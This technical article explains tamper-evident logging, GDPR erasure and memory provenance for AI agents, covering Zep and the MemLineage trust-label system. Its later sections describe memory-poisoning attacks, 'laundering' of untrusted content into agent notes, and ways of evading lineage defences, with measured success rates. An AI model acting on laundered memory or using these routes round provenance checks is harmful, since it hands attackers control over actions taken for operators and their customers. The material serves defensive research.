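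Official guidance doesn't settle whether such a leftover hash is anonymous. The EDPB finished its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, called them a missed opportunity to explain when hashing might effectively anonymise data after the SRB ruling. The EDPB's separate guidelines on anonymisation were still a draft in August, according to the law firm Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026). Until the guidance is clearer, the shop should treat the identifiers and hashes as personal data that it has a reason to keep for a limited time.

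### Detecting an altered log

Once the text is gone, the auditor depends heavily on the log, and a log is easy to edit. If an employee changes "revision 7" to "revision 8", which allows refunds for 45 days, the headphones refund looks correct. Article 12 does not require logs to be protected against such edits.

A *hash chain* like ContextNest's makes such changes detectable, because a changed entry no longer fits the values after it. Each entry *e*ᵢ gets the value

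*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two texts. But an employee who can rewrite the log can also recompute all the later values in seconds, and the new chain will look valid. The change can be detected only if someone outside the shop holds one of the old values. The shop could send its latest value to the auditor every midnight. Any later change to those entries would then produce a mismatch with the auditor's copy, although someone could still alter the day's entries before midnight.

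To check one refund against the midnight value, the auditor has to recompute the chain from that entry onwards. The agent makes 40,000 model calls a day, so this could require reading thousands of records about other customers, which fits badly with data minimisation.

A *Merkle tree* avoids that. The program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one value is left, the *root*. With four entries:

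root = H( H( H(*e*₁) ‖ H(*e*₂) ) ‖ H( H(*e*₃) ‖ H(*e*₄) ) )

To prove that *e*₃ is in the log, the shop shows the auditor *e*₃, H(*e*₄), and the combined hash of the first pair. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the root received at midnight. For 40,000 entries, the auditor needs at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, and sees no other customer's record. Each entry should include a random salt, because otherwise the auditor could guess the contents of *e*₄ and check the guess against H(*e*₄). Public logs of website security certificates use Merkle trees for the same kind of check.

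The shop can erase the texts without breaking the chain, because they are in the separate store and the chain covers only the log. Removing a log entry completely breaks the calculation in both structures, but the shop can still erase the entry's contents if it built the chain from a salted hash of each entry rather than from the entry itself. It then deletes the entry and its salt and leaves the hash in place, so the later values still match.

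An auditor who finds a gap will want to know whether the shop was obeying the law or hiding something. To explain the gap, the shop can add a *signed deletion marker*, a new entry that records what it deleted, when, on what ground and who approved it, without naming the customer. The digital signature lets outsiders check which key signed the marker, but it doesn't prove that the stated ground is true. An employee covering up a fraud could sign a marker that cites an invented erasure request, so the auditor should compare the markers with the requests the shop received.

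None of these methods can detect an event that the program never recorded. If somebody switches off logging for one refund, the chain links the entry before it directly to the entry after it. The auditor can find such gaps only by comparing the log with records that other companies keep. If the model provider bills the shop for 40,000 calls and the log has 39,990, ten are missing. The payment company's list may also show a refund that has no source record.

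A false entry is just as hard to catch. If a bug makes the harness write "revision 8" whenever it supplies revision 7, the chain will protect the wrong version number. The shop could also keep two complete logs and show a different one to each auditor, though the auditors would notice if they compared roots.

### How far protected logs are in use

Wang and colleagues also found little reported use of *attested* traces, where some trusted party or hardware vouches for the record. Actual use may be higher, since a bank may protect its logs without publishing anything about it. Wang and colleagues warn that their conclusions about monitoring and runtime controls deserve more caution than the rest, because more of the work on those topics has not been peer reviewed.

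Existing tools include ContextNest and Google's open-source Trillian, which maintains Merkle trees for logs of any kind. Individual authors have also proposed formats for signed or hash-linked records of what agents do. They published these as *Internet-Drafts*, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it remains a proposal with no official status unless the organisation adopts it and eventually publishes it as a standard. Drafts also expire after six months unless their authors update them, so a company that builds its log on one should store a copy of the draft with the log.

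## Zep: keeping the sources of a memory built from several

The shop also had to delete any memories that the agent had written from the customer's texts in order to erase her data. The chain of links from such a *derived memory* back to its sources is its *lineage*. The lineage of m-318 needs two links, one to the January chat and one to the order history.

*How Zep tracks provenance in agent memory* (Zep, 2026) describes a way to keep such links. The company sells a memory product for agents, also called Zep. Graphiti, the part that builds the memory, is open source.

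### Why one source identifier is not enough

Many databases store one source identifier with each value. This works in a data warehouse, where a program copies or converts each value by fixed rules, so the value has one known origin. It does not work when a language model writes the values.

The model may read several sources in one prompt and write a single fact that draws on any of them. The wording of the fact usually matches none of the sources, so nobody can later find where it came from by searching for the text.

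The system may also merge two entries that describe the same person. If "J. Smith" came from a chat and "John Smith" from an order, the merged entry has two sources, and a field that holds only one identifier can't record both.

New data also overrides old data. If the customer moves house, the source identifier for her old address doesn't show which source supplied the new one. Zep's founder argues in the talk *Citation Needed* (Chalef, 2026) that a running log of all these changes soon becomes hard to manage.

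### Episodes, entities and facts

Zep keeps every input word for word as an *episode*, which can be a chat message, a piece of a document or a database record. A model extracts *entities*, such as people and products, from the episodes, along with *facts*, which are short statements that connect two entities. In Zep's main example, the fact "Patient has a penicillin allergy" connects the entities "patient" and "penicillin."

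Each fact carries a list of episode identifiers. Chalef describes what happens when a new episode arrives:

1. The model extracts entities and possible facts from it.
2. The system compares the entities with those it already has and merges any that are the same. The merged entity keeps the episodes of both.
3. The system compares the facts with existing ones. If a fact is already there, the new episode joins its list. If the new episode contradicts an old fact, the system marks the old fact as no longer true but doesn't delete it.

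In Chalef's example of the third step, a customer loves Adidas shoes. Three months later his pair falls apart and he returns it with an angry message. The system adds the facts that he returned the shoes and was unhappy with Adidas, and invalidates the old preference for Adidas.

An episode on the list doesn't always support the fact. According to Zep's documentation page *Episode metadata projection*, the list includes the episode that first produced the fact, later episodes that repeat it, and later episodes that invalidate it. The program can log the first link directly because it can identify the episode given to the model. The other links depend on a judgment that two texts agree or conflict. Zep records which episode invalidated a fact, so an auditor should check that record before counting the listed episodes as evidence for the fact.

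The list can also leave out episodes that the model used. Graphiti gives the model some recent episodes as context for the new one, according to a description on Mintlify, a documentation site. Suppose a clinic's chatbot asks, "Have you ever reacted badly to penicillin?" and the patient replies, "Yes, a bad rash." The model can extract the allergy from the reply only because it also has the question. If the links work as Zep's documentation describes, the list for this fact contains the reply but probably not the question.

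Because these lists change, an agent's source record should include a copy of the list as it was at the time of the model call. An auditor who opens the fact later may find episodes that arrived after the call, or miss some that the operator has since deleted.

### When a fact was true and when the system knew

Zep stores two pairs of times for each fact. One pair covers when the fact was true in the world, which *Graph-based Agent Memory*, a 2026 survey, calls "valid time". The other covers when the system recorded the fact and when it marked the fact as out of date. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a paper on a different memory system, lists the four times as valid, invalid, created and expired.

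In an invented example, the headphones customer moves from Leeds to York on 1 March 2026 but doesn't tell the shop until 20 May.

| Fact | Valid from | Invalid from | Created | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer lives in Leeds | 2019 | 1 March 2026 | 12 January 2026 | 20 May 2026 |
| Customer lives in York | 1 March 2026 | Still true | 20 May 2026 | Still current |

On 10 April the agent sends a parcel to Leeds. An auditor with only the first pair of times would find that she lived in York by then and might blame the agent for ignoring its memory. The second pair shows that the agent's memory did not yet include her move to York.

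The model has to infer some of these dates from phrases such as "last Friday", which are easy to get wrong. Storing the times also doesn't guarantee that a search uses them. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time during retrieval, while a page on Zep's website says that its searches return the fact that was valid at the time of the query. Whether a search uses the times may depend on how the operator connects to the system. In *erasing what was extracted*, a developer writing as mdproctor found that Graphiti's Python library can filter by time but its web server can't. The server does return the dates with each fact, so the operator's own program can filter the results.

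### Any source or every source

In Zep's example, the penicillin allergy comes from three episodes: an export from the patient's clinical record, a laboratory report, and a message the patient typed into an intake chat. An agent that retrieves only the sentence about the allergy, without the lists of episodes that show its sources, can't tell a doctor whether a clinician confirmed the allergy or the patient mentioned it in passing.

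The operator can tag each episode when it enters the system, for example with `verified=true`. Zep then combines the tags of all the episodes behind a fact. If the clinical record and the laboratory report are tagged `verified=true` and the chat is tagged `verified=false`, the fact gets both tags. Whether to treat it as verified depends on whether wrongly accepting it would be worse than wrongly rejecting it.

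| Fact | Worse mistake | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has a penicillin allergy | Ignoring a real allergy | Count it if any source is verified |
| Consent is on file for the procedure | Going ahead without consent | Count it only if every source is verified |

A patient wrongly recorded as allergic gets a different antibiotic, but a patient could die if the clinic ignores a real allergy. For consent, a false record is the greater danger, and checking again only causes a delay.

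For allergies, even the any-source rule may be too strict. If a patient has mentioned an allergy only to the chatbot, it has no verified source, so a search for verified facts would miss it. Chalef's version, in which any report of an allergy should block the prescription, verified or not, is safer. The tag can then help a doctor decide how to follow up on the report.

Zep's search has only the any-source rule built in, so a fact matches a filter if at least one of its episodes does. Operators can join conditions with AND, according to Zep's blog post, but this doesn't produce the all-source rule. The search "source is clinical record AND verified is true" finds facts with at least one episode that meets both conditions, whatever the other episodes are. Consent requires the all-source rule, so the operator's own program has to check every episode.

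Zep returns the combined tags with the fact, but they don't show whether every source episode had a tag, because Zep removes duplicate values and an episode without a tag adds nothing to the combination.

| Tags on the fact's two episodes | Combined tag | Is every source verified? |
|---|---|---|
| true, true | true | Yes |
| true, false | true, false | No |
| true, no tag | true | No |

The first and third rows have the same combined tag, so a program that relies on it could accept consent from an untagged chat message. This could easily have happened before a change in July 2026. Until then, the tags that operators put on individual chat messages never reached the graph, according to Zep's new-features note *Filter, sort, and paginate when listing graph objects*.

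When an episode invalidates a fact, Zep adds the episode to that fact's list. Suppose a specialist tests the patient and writes a verified letter ruling out the allergy. A search for verified facts would then return the old allergy because of the letter that contradicts it, so the search should also exclude facts that are no longer valid.

Neither rule accounts for how the sources fit together. Suppose a signed form gives consent to a knee operation, and the patient writes in a chat that it is the left knee. The fact "Patient consents to surgery on the left knee" needs both sources, so the all-source rule correctly rejects it. But if the form already specifies the left knee, the form is enough by itself, and the rule would reject valid consent just because the patient also mentioned the knee in a chat. The list of episodes is the same in both cases, so a person has to read the episodes to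 tell which case applies.

### Deleting one source of several

Zep keeps a list of the episodes behind each fact. When an operator deletes an episode, Zep removes only the facts that came from that episode alone.

If the patient asks the clinic to delete the intake chat, the fact "Patient prefers contact by chat" is deleted too, because it came only from that chat. The allergy stays because the clinical record and the laboratory report still support it.

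This rule is sensible, but different versions of the software have followed different rules. According to an older version of Zep's documentation, deleting an episode deletes every fact associated with it. In a copy of Graphiti's code on Glama, a website that displays the code of tools for agents, the function `remove_episode` deletes a fact if the deleted episode is the first on the fact's list, even if later episodes support it. That copy is older than the blog post, so Zep may have changed the function since. mdproctor found that Graphiti's web server deletes the episode but leaves all its facts in place, and the server code on Glama confirms this.

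If the intake chat was the first of the three to mention the allergy, deleting it would have these results:

| Version | Penicillin allergy | Contact preference |
|---|---|---|
| Zep's current documentation | Stays | Goes |
| Zep's older documentation | Goes | Goes |
| Graphiti's `remove_episode`, older copy | Goes | Goes |
| Graphiti's web server | Stays | Stays |

Under the second and third versions, a request to delete a chat would remove an allergy warning that two clinical documents support. Under the fourth, the clinic would tell the patient that the data was gone when it wasn't. The developer mdproctor had connected another program to the server and advertised this deletion as suitable for GDPR requests. After finding the problem, mdproctor withdrew the feature and required any such feature to delete the source and everything derived from it. An operator should test deletion on a few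 invented facts before relying on it.

### What an erasure leaves behind

The current rule also leaves some information in place. If the shop had used Zep and the customer asked the shop to delete only the January chat, Zep would remove the fact that she was upset about a refund but keep the fact that she buys often, which came from her orders.

But Zep also writes a summary of each entity. Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph* warns that deleting an episode doesn't rewrite the names or summaries of entities that other episodes mention, so these may still contain the deleted information. Zep never deletes a user's own entity along with an episode, so the customer's summary will remain. It could still include the sentence saying that she was upset about a slow refund, which led the agent to approve the wrong refund in May. The agent can keep using that sentence, but nobody can trace it to the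 deleted chat. Keeping the sentence is also a problem if she has a legal right to have the chat erased.

A surviving fact can also contain more than its remaining sources support. Suppose the intake chat produced the fact "Patient has had a penicillin allergy since her pregnancy in 2019," and the model later treated the laboratory report as a repeat of it. The report confirms the allergy but doesn't mention a pregnancy. After the clinic deletes the chat, the fact remains because of the report, probably in its original wording.

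An invalidating episode may also keep a fact in the graph. If one message says that the customer lives in Leeds and a later one says that she has moved to York, both are on the list for the Leeds fact. Going by the documentation, deleting only the first message therefore leaves the old address in the graph. Zep's blog post describes a slightly different rule, under which a fact needs an episode that *supports* it, so the same deletion would remove the old address.

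If the customer wants everything erased, the shop can delete her as a user, which removes her messages and her whole graph. The shop has to do a separate search of any graphs it shares between users. Zep deletes data in the background, so the shop should wait until the task has finished before confirming the deletion to her.

For smaller deletions, the shop could have the model rewrite the affected summaries from the remaining episodes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes a stricter design by Zhao and colleagues. When someone deletes a source, the system first withdraws everything derived from it, then restores only what it has checked against the remaining sources. This cut the use of invalid memories to nearly zero. The design works only if the system has kept the links between sources and what was derived from them,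 as Zep does for its facts.

### A good link to a wrong fact

Zep can record exactly where a fact came from, but the model can still extract the fact incorrectly. If a patient writes, "My brother is allergic to penicillin," the model may record the allergy as the patient's own. The recorded fact still links to the right message. Because Zep keeps the original words, a doctor who opens the link will spot the mistake, but an agent that reads only the recorded fact won't.

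If the model overlooks an allergy in a long document, it records no fact, so there is no link to follow. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), discussing a graph memory called HippoRAG, concludes that such systems are only as good as their extraction. Many of their errors now come from extracting entities rather than from searching the graph.

Merging can also combine two different people by mistake. A father and son who are both "J. Smith" might become one patient with the father's allergies and the son's prescriptions. Each fact is still linked to the episodes it came from, so someone can separate the two people if the original documents include dates of birth.

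A wrong invalidation is harder to undo. Suppose the clinical record lists the penicillin allergy, and the patient writes, "I had amoxicillin last month and felt fine." Amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, so the model might conclude that the allergy is no longer true, although the patient may have misremembered the name of the drug. If the clinic later deletes the message, the allergy stays invalidated, and somebody has to restore it by hand. Zep's description of this step mentions no check that the new source is at least as reliable as the old one. (An attacker could also send such a message on purpose.)

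Chalef says that the model extracts entities and facts in a single step, which keeps the cost down, and that a later "reflection" step checks them for accuracy. The talk gives no error rates for either step.

### What outsiders have tested

Most of the evidence about Zep comes from the company. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025), whose five authors all worked there, reports that the system outperformed an earlier one, MemGPT, on a test of memory retrieval. The test measured whether the system retrieved the right information, but not whether its source links were right.

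No independent study seems to have measured how often Zep's lists of episodes are correct and complete. As a basic test, reviewers could take 200 random facts, read the episodes listed for each, and count how many facts those episodes support. Finding missing episodes would take longer, because reviewers would have to search the rest of the store.

The survey by Ding and colleagues cites related work by Kwon and by Jung and colleagues. Kwon found that a memory that keeps an outdated conclusion but drops its source is worse than an empty memory, because the agent stays confident and can't correct itself. Saving the source first fixed this, which supports Zep's decision to keep every episode word for word. Jung and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether updates and removals carry through to the entries that depend on them. Current systems scored 3% and 1% on two of its tasks, so this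 part of the problem appears far from solved.

Wolff and Bennati compared the costs of three memory frameworks, Graphiti, Mem0 and Cognee. Plain retrieval, which searches the stored text directly, matched the best accuracy at about an eighth of the most expensive framework's total cost. Zep reports that it has since cut the model costs of building its graphs by 40% in six months, but gives no absolute figure.

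Plain retrieval also makes lineage much simpler, because the agent receives each passage in its original words and each passage has one source. But the operator loses the record of which facts have since changed, and has to rely on the agent to notice when two passages conflict. Plain retrieval may well be the better choice for an operator whose agent only needs to look up past chats.

### How other memory systems compare

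Wang and colleagues rated seven memory systems on how well they support accountability. Their scale distinguishes full support, partial support, and "exposed only", which means the system exposes the necessary information but does nothing with it.

| System | Writing | Retrieval | Conflicts | Outdated items | Checking against evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | Partial | Partial | None | None | None |
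| Reflexion | Partial | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| MemoryBank | Partial | Full | Exposed only | Exposed only | None |
| MemGPT | Full | Full | Exposed only | Exposed only | None |
| LongMem | Partial | Full | None | Partial | None |
| Mem0 | Full | Full | Exposed only | Partial | Partial |
| A-MEM | Full | Full | Exposed only | Partial | None |

None of the seven has full support in any of the last three columns. Security tools that monitor an agent from outside handle conflicts and evidence better, but they track how the agent uses a memory during one run, and the information they collect doesn't last beyond that session.

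Zep isn't in the comparison. Judging by its own documentation, it would do better than all seven on conflicts and outdated items, because it has explicit rules for both. It would probably get "partial" at most on checking against evidence, because the only check the documentation describes is the reflection step.

SurrealDB's memory system instead keeps each source's assertion as a separate record and stores a disagreement between sources as an "uncertainty". In the penicillin example, the agent could receive the clinical record's assertion and the patient's message separately, each with its own source and trust level. This avoids the any-or-all question and makes deletion simpler, but the agent has more text to read and has to weigh the sources itself.

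Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern across a much larger set of 435 works. Retrieval appears in 269 of them, auditing in 88, deletion in 66, and undoing the effects of a bad memory in only 27. They call the work on auditing sparse, and shallow where it exists. Their most concrete example is an interface that shows people an agent's memories and lets them edit one to see how the agent's behaviour changes. This helps users correct the agent, but without saved links an auditor can't find out which memory led to a past decision or where that memory came from. Many consumer assistants also let users view and delete what the assistant remembers, but their public controls rarely show which conversations a memory came from.

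Ding and colleagues judge that graphs that record times, including Zep's, preserve sources better than summaries do. They add that nobody has yet validated that these graphs keep a fact's full history as the data changes.

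## MemLineage: passing a source's trust label to derived memories

Links like Zep's let an auditor trace a memory back to its sources, but they don't stop the agent from acting on a memory from an unreliable source. To prevent that, the memory needs a *trust label*, which shows how far the agent may rely on it. The label also has to stay attached when the model rewrites the source in its own words.

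In an invented example, the shop's agent reads on the headphone maker's website in June that the maker offers full refunds for 60 days on headphones bought directly from its site. The agent saves this as memory item m-402: "Full refunds on these headphones within 60 days." In July, a customer asks for a refund on headphones bought from the shop 50 days earlier. The agent finds m-402, mistakes it for shop policy and approves the refund.

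The shop would never let another company's web page set its refund policy. But by July the prompt contains only a note in the agent's own words, and nothing marks it as outside content. The error here was accidental, since the page was accurate and the agent dropped a condition. An attacker could exploit the same weakness for *memory poisoning*, putting false or hostile content into an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions.

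Xu, Xiao and colleagues call this loss of the source "laundering" in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026). Rewriting keeps the content but loses the record of the low-trust source that should limit its use.

### How often notes lose their source

Xu and colleagues had models turn untrusted content into memory notes. They measured how often a note laundered that content, by presenting it as the user's own history or an established procedure, and how often it led to an unauthorised action. On one test set, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, produced a laundered note in 99.0% of cases, but the action followed in only 8.3%. Another request or another model might still act on the same notes, so a low attack success rate doesn't mean that the memory is clean. These rates are probably near the worst case, because the models were old and their instructions asked for helpful notes but didn't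 ask them to track sources.

Newer models have the problem too. For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of histories in which the same claim is stated by the user in one and comes only from a tool, an outside document or the assistant in the other. They tested seven ways of writing memories on seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. In the other combination, the model saved none of the claims that the user hadn't made.

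On average, the models saved such a claim in 26.0% of cases and gave it too much authority in 17.8%, or about two thirds of the claims they saved. The models gave the claim too much authority in 55.8% of cases when the researchers required them to keep it. When the researchers also asked them to record who made the claim and whether the user had agreed, the figure fell to 9.9%. An operator who relies on the wording of the notes would therefore still have claims with too much authority in about one case in ten.

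Filtering the original text doesn't help much either. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tried a keyword filter on new memories and an expiry date on word-for-word tool output. Neither changed the results for any of six models, because the lasting content is in the model's own notes.

### What a MemLineage entry contains

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a memory system that stores a trust label outside the text of each note, along with the note's parents. The web page gets its own entry, here m-401, and m-402 points to it. The main fields of m-402 might look like this:

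| Field | Value for m-402 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | m-402 |
| Content | "Full refunds on these headphones within 60 days." |
| Writer | The shop's agent |
| Source hash | A hash of the original data, here the web page |
| Context hash | A hash of the whole prompt when the agent wrote the note |
| Trust level | 3 |
| Parents | m-401 (the web page), m-390 (the shop's product description) |
| Weights | 0.9 for m-401, 0.6 for m-390 |
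| Signature | A value computed from all the other fields with the agent's private key |

An entry also has a timestamp and a random value. The trust level runs from 0 to 3, and higher numbers mean less trust. Level 0 is trusted, 1 is derived from trusted sources, 2 is derived from untrusted ones, and 3 is external, such as a fetched web page.

Each writer has its own key for signing entries. When the agent retrieves an entry, the program checks the signature against the writer's public key and drops the entry if the check fails. An attacker who changes the trust level in the database from 3 to 0 therefore makes the entry unusable. MemLineage also logs the entries in a Merkle tree, so a deletion leaves a visible marker.

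The signature on m-402, like the one on a deletion marker, can't show that the content is true. It is valid because the agent did write the note, so a system that checks only signatures would accept it. To decide whether to trust the note, the system also needs the note's parents and their weights.

MemLineage trusts the user's prompts. That suits a personal assistant, which spends its user's own money, but the shop's users are its customers. A customer's message shouldn't be able to authorise her own refund, so the shop would have to give customers' messages a lower trust level.

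### The rule for passing on a label

When the agent writes a new entry *c*, MemLineage computes its trust level from its parents:

trust(*c*) = max over all parents *p* of [*w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*] · trust(*p*)

The weight *w*(*p*, *c*) of the link between parent *p* and new entry *c* is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how much the parent contributed. The square bracket is 1 if the weight is above the threshold *τ* and 0 otherwise, so the new entry takes the least trusted level among the parents whose weight is above *τ*.

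With a threshold of 0.3, both parents of m-402 count. The web page has level 3 and the product description has level 0 (fully trusted), so the note gets level 3. If the page's weight were 0.2, only the product description would count, and the note would get level 0.

This is the every-source rule from the consent example, applied to the strong parents.

Ouyang and Hou prove that if a path of links leads from an entry with level 2 or 3 to a later entry, and every link's weight is above the threshold, the later entry also has level 2 or 3. The proof goes one link at a time. A new entry's level is a maximum that includes the level of every parent whose link weight is above the threshold, so it can't be lower than any of those parents' levels.

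If every path has at least one link whose weight is at or below the threshold, the theorem guarantees nothing, so the protection is only as reliable as the weights.

### Where the weights come from

MemLineage has three ways to set a source's weight. The simplest gives every source in the prompt a weight of 1, which only records that the source was present. Another uses a second language model to judge how much each source influenced the note. The last adds up attention weights, much like the methods that need less compute in the section on ContextCite. Ouyang and Hou haven't yet tested the attention method.

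The presence method meets the theorem's condition automatically, as long as the program records every parent and the threshold is below 1. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) prove a related result for a system that erases everything derived from a deleted message. Their "sound" rule treats every text in the writer's prompt (new messages, recent conversation and retrieved memories) as a parent. If the sources are independent of each other, a source can affect only the notes descended from it. The prompt for any other note contained no descendant of that source, so nothing from the source could have reached the note.

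That rule would also have recorded the chatbot's question about penicillin, which Zep's list of episodes probably leaves out. Ameur and colleagues compared it with a rule that picks only the three texts most similar to the note. The second rule gives no guarantee, because the note can copy a detail from a fourth text.

However, counting everything makes labels spread very widely. In experiments by Ameur and colleagues, a summary of a whole session typically drew on more than 100 conversation turns, directly or through earlier summaries, and erasing 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When the model wrote its notes from four turns at a time, erasing 1% of the turns erased 3.8%. Untrusted labels would spread in the same way, so an agent that summarizes whole sessions could soon have very few trusted memories. Writing each note from a small amount of text avoids most of this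 spread.

A judge can narrow the labels further, but the theorem's condition then depends on a model's judgment. The judge also reads text that an attacker may have written. MemLineage gives it the sources as quoted data and tells it not to follow any instructions in them. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The judge reads only the first 2,000 characters of each source, so it could underrate a long page whose relevant passage comes later.

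### How a label can fade along a chain

The threshold applies to each link separately. Suppose the agent uses m-402 to write a product summary, then uses that summary to write a weekly digest, and so on. Ouyang and Hou modelled a judge that grows less confident at each step, so that link *K* has the weight 0.9 × 0.7^(*K*−1). This is what happens to the label under three thresholds:

| Link | Weight | Passes at 0.1? | Passes at 0.3? | Passes at 0.5? |
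|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.31 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.22 | Yes | No | No |

With a threshold of 0.3, the label barely passes the fourth link and stops at the fifth. The entry after the fifth link counts as trusted, and so does everything the agent later derives from it alone. Raising the threshold makes the system less strict, not more as an operator might expect, because more links become too weak to carry the label.

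Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of five links and at most 0.30 for chains of three. Both are safe under this schedule, but by the formula, any threshold below 0.216 works for five links and any below 0.441 works for three. The recommended thresholds are lower because the researchers tested only seven values, with none between 0.10 and 0.30 or between 0.30 and 0.50. A threshold of 0.10 would also work for seven links.

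The schedule is an assumption. A fifth summary may depend on the fourth as much as the second depends on the first, so a real judge's weights might stay level or vary without any pattern. But long chains are risky even with a good judge. If it recognised 95% of links, each independently, a label would be passed along all five links only 77% of the time.

### Entries with no strong parent

MemLineage marks an entry as trusted if none of its parents has a weight above the threshold. Ouyang and Hou defend this default by arguing that the system shouldn't invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence, but they acknowledge that it is the most permissive choice for the later check.

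The default would make sense if a missing link meant that no untrusted source was involved. Often it means only that the program or the judge missed one. Ouyang and Hou describe three situations in which their own system wrongly allows an action:

- The program never recorded the untrusted parent.
- The judge gave the untrusted parent a weight of 0.20 when the threshold was 0.3. (At 0.50, the system blocked the action.)
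- The label faded over a chain of five links, as in the table above.

To prevent the first problem, MemLineage treats the latest search results as possible parents of the next note. As the paper describes it, a new search replaces the previous results. So if the agent read the maker's page, searched for something else and then wrote m-402, the page might not be among the note's parents.

If the judge is temporarily unavailable, the program gives the link a low weight. The paper describes this as the safe response, but under its formula, a weight at or below the threshold removes the link and can make the note trusted. A weight of 1 would be safer.

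Operators can choose stricter settings. One refuses any sensitive action that relies on a memory with no recorded parents. Another sets the threshold for recorded links to zero, so that any positive weight passes the label on. In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, these two settings and a lower threshold for long chains together closed all three gaps. The rule on missing parents also blocked one of four legitimate tasks, in which the user had directly saved an instruction to send an email. The user's own entry has no parents, so the rule treats it like a note whose parent records were lost. The shop could avoid this by also checking who wrote the entry.

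### The check before an action

A label protects the shop only if it affects what the agent is allowed to do. MemLineage puts each memory into the prompt with its label attached. When the agent tries to use a sensitive tool, such as one that sends money, a separate program checks the labels and can allow the call, refuse it, ask the user, or remove the untrusted memory and let the agent try again.

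The program can also replace a single value. The operator lists which kinds of source may supply each value. For example, a payment's recipient might have to come from a trusted bill or directly from the user. If the agent takes the recipient from an untrusted note and a trusted bill lists a different one, the program substitutes the bill's recipient and records the change.

This works well when the danger lies in a particular value, but in the shop's case the 60-day claim affected whether the agent called the refund tool at all. The call's values, an order number and an amount, both come from the order lookup. The check the paper describes covers the memories that a call's values mention, so it might miss m-402. The shop could fix this by making the tool require one more value, the rule that justifies the refund, and accept it only from the policy store.

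### What the tests show

Ouyang and Hou's main test compares MemLineage with no defence and with signatures alone, against three types of attack.

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Entry saved through the agent | Note derived from an untrusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures only | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| MemLineage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

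This test is entirely scripted, with no language model, and the simulated agent carries out the harmful action whenever the defence lets it. The researchers ran the test 1,000 times with identical results, as expected from a fixed program. The test confirms that the software follows its rules and that signatures can't replace lineage. It doesn't test the judge, because every source in the prompt got a weight of 1.

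In the live trials, a model summarised an outside document in one session and saw only the summary in the next. With gpt-5.3-codex, the unwanted action occurred in five of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (11% to 47% and 0% to 16%), and a difference this large would occur about one time in 20 even if the defence did nothing. With gpt-5.4-mini, the action occurred in two of ten runs without a defence and in none of ten with it. gpt-5.2 never attempted the action under any condition, so its runs provide no evidence about the defence.

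In an earlier live run, with one trial for each combination, no attack succeeded even without a defence. Ouyang and Hou explain that the user's request was unrelated to the harmful action, so the model had no reason to take it.

The researchers also tried the final check on six pairs of banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard security benchmark. With the agent set to trust whatever its tools returned, the attack succeeded on all six pairs without a defence and on none with MemLineage. However, AgentDojo has no long-term memory, and they took the trusted values from the benchmark's own answer data. The result therefore shows that the check works when the labels are right, but not how often they would be right in practice.

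None of the live tests used an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### Louck's argument against content and lineage

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that defences like MemLineage rely on something an attacker can change. A system that judges a memory by its content can be fooled by rewording. A system that judges it by its lineage fails if the link to the untrusted source breaks or appears to lead to a trusted one. Louck names three ways this can happen:

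- The agent summarises untrusted content as its own note, and the link to the source disappears.
- A trusted tool receives untrusted content and returns it as part of its output.
- Several untrusted items repeat a claim, which makes it look as if independent sources agree.

Louck calls a defence *malleable* if any of these can raise a memory's authority without the consent of someone trusted. If *D*(*x*) is the authority that the defence gives to memory *x*, and *T* is any sequence of such changes, a safe defence needs

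*D*(*T*(*x*)) ≤ *D*(*x*)

for every *x* and every *T*.

Louck used a model checker, a program that goes through every possible state of a simplified system. The system had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two trusted sources to confirm an untrusted value. Every defence based on content, or on a link inferred from content, failed within three steps, in which the agent saved untrusted content, reworded it, and acted on it. Louck's own design stayed safe in all 3,270 states it could reach. Louck argued, partly by hand, that this also holds for larger systems.

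Louck then tested simplified versions of several types of defence on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Louck's design | 0% | 0% |

The lineage row comes from a rule that Louck wrote to represent this type of defence, not from MemLineage's own software. The rule allows an action unless a link still leads to an untrusted source, and in this benchmark summarising removes the link. This result matches a version of MemLineage whose judge has missed the source, but not one that records everything in the prompt, because there the program saves the web page as a parent of m-402 however the agent words the note.

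The summarising attack is therefore mainly an argument against MemLineage's default, but changing the default has drawbacks. Louck used three models to compare the usual lineage rule with a stricter one that refuses any action without a clearly trusted source. The stricter rule cut the success rate of summarising attacks from 78% to 0%. But it also blocked every legitimate action whose sources were unclear, and 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded.

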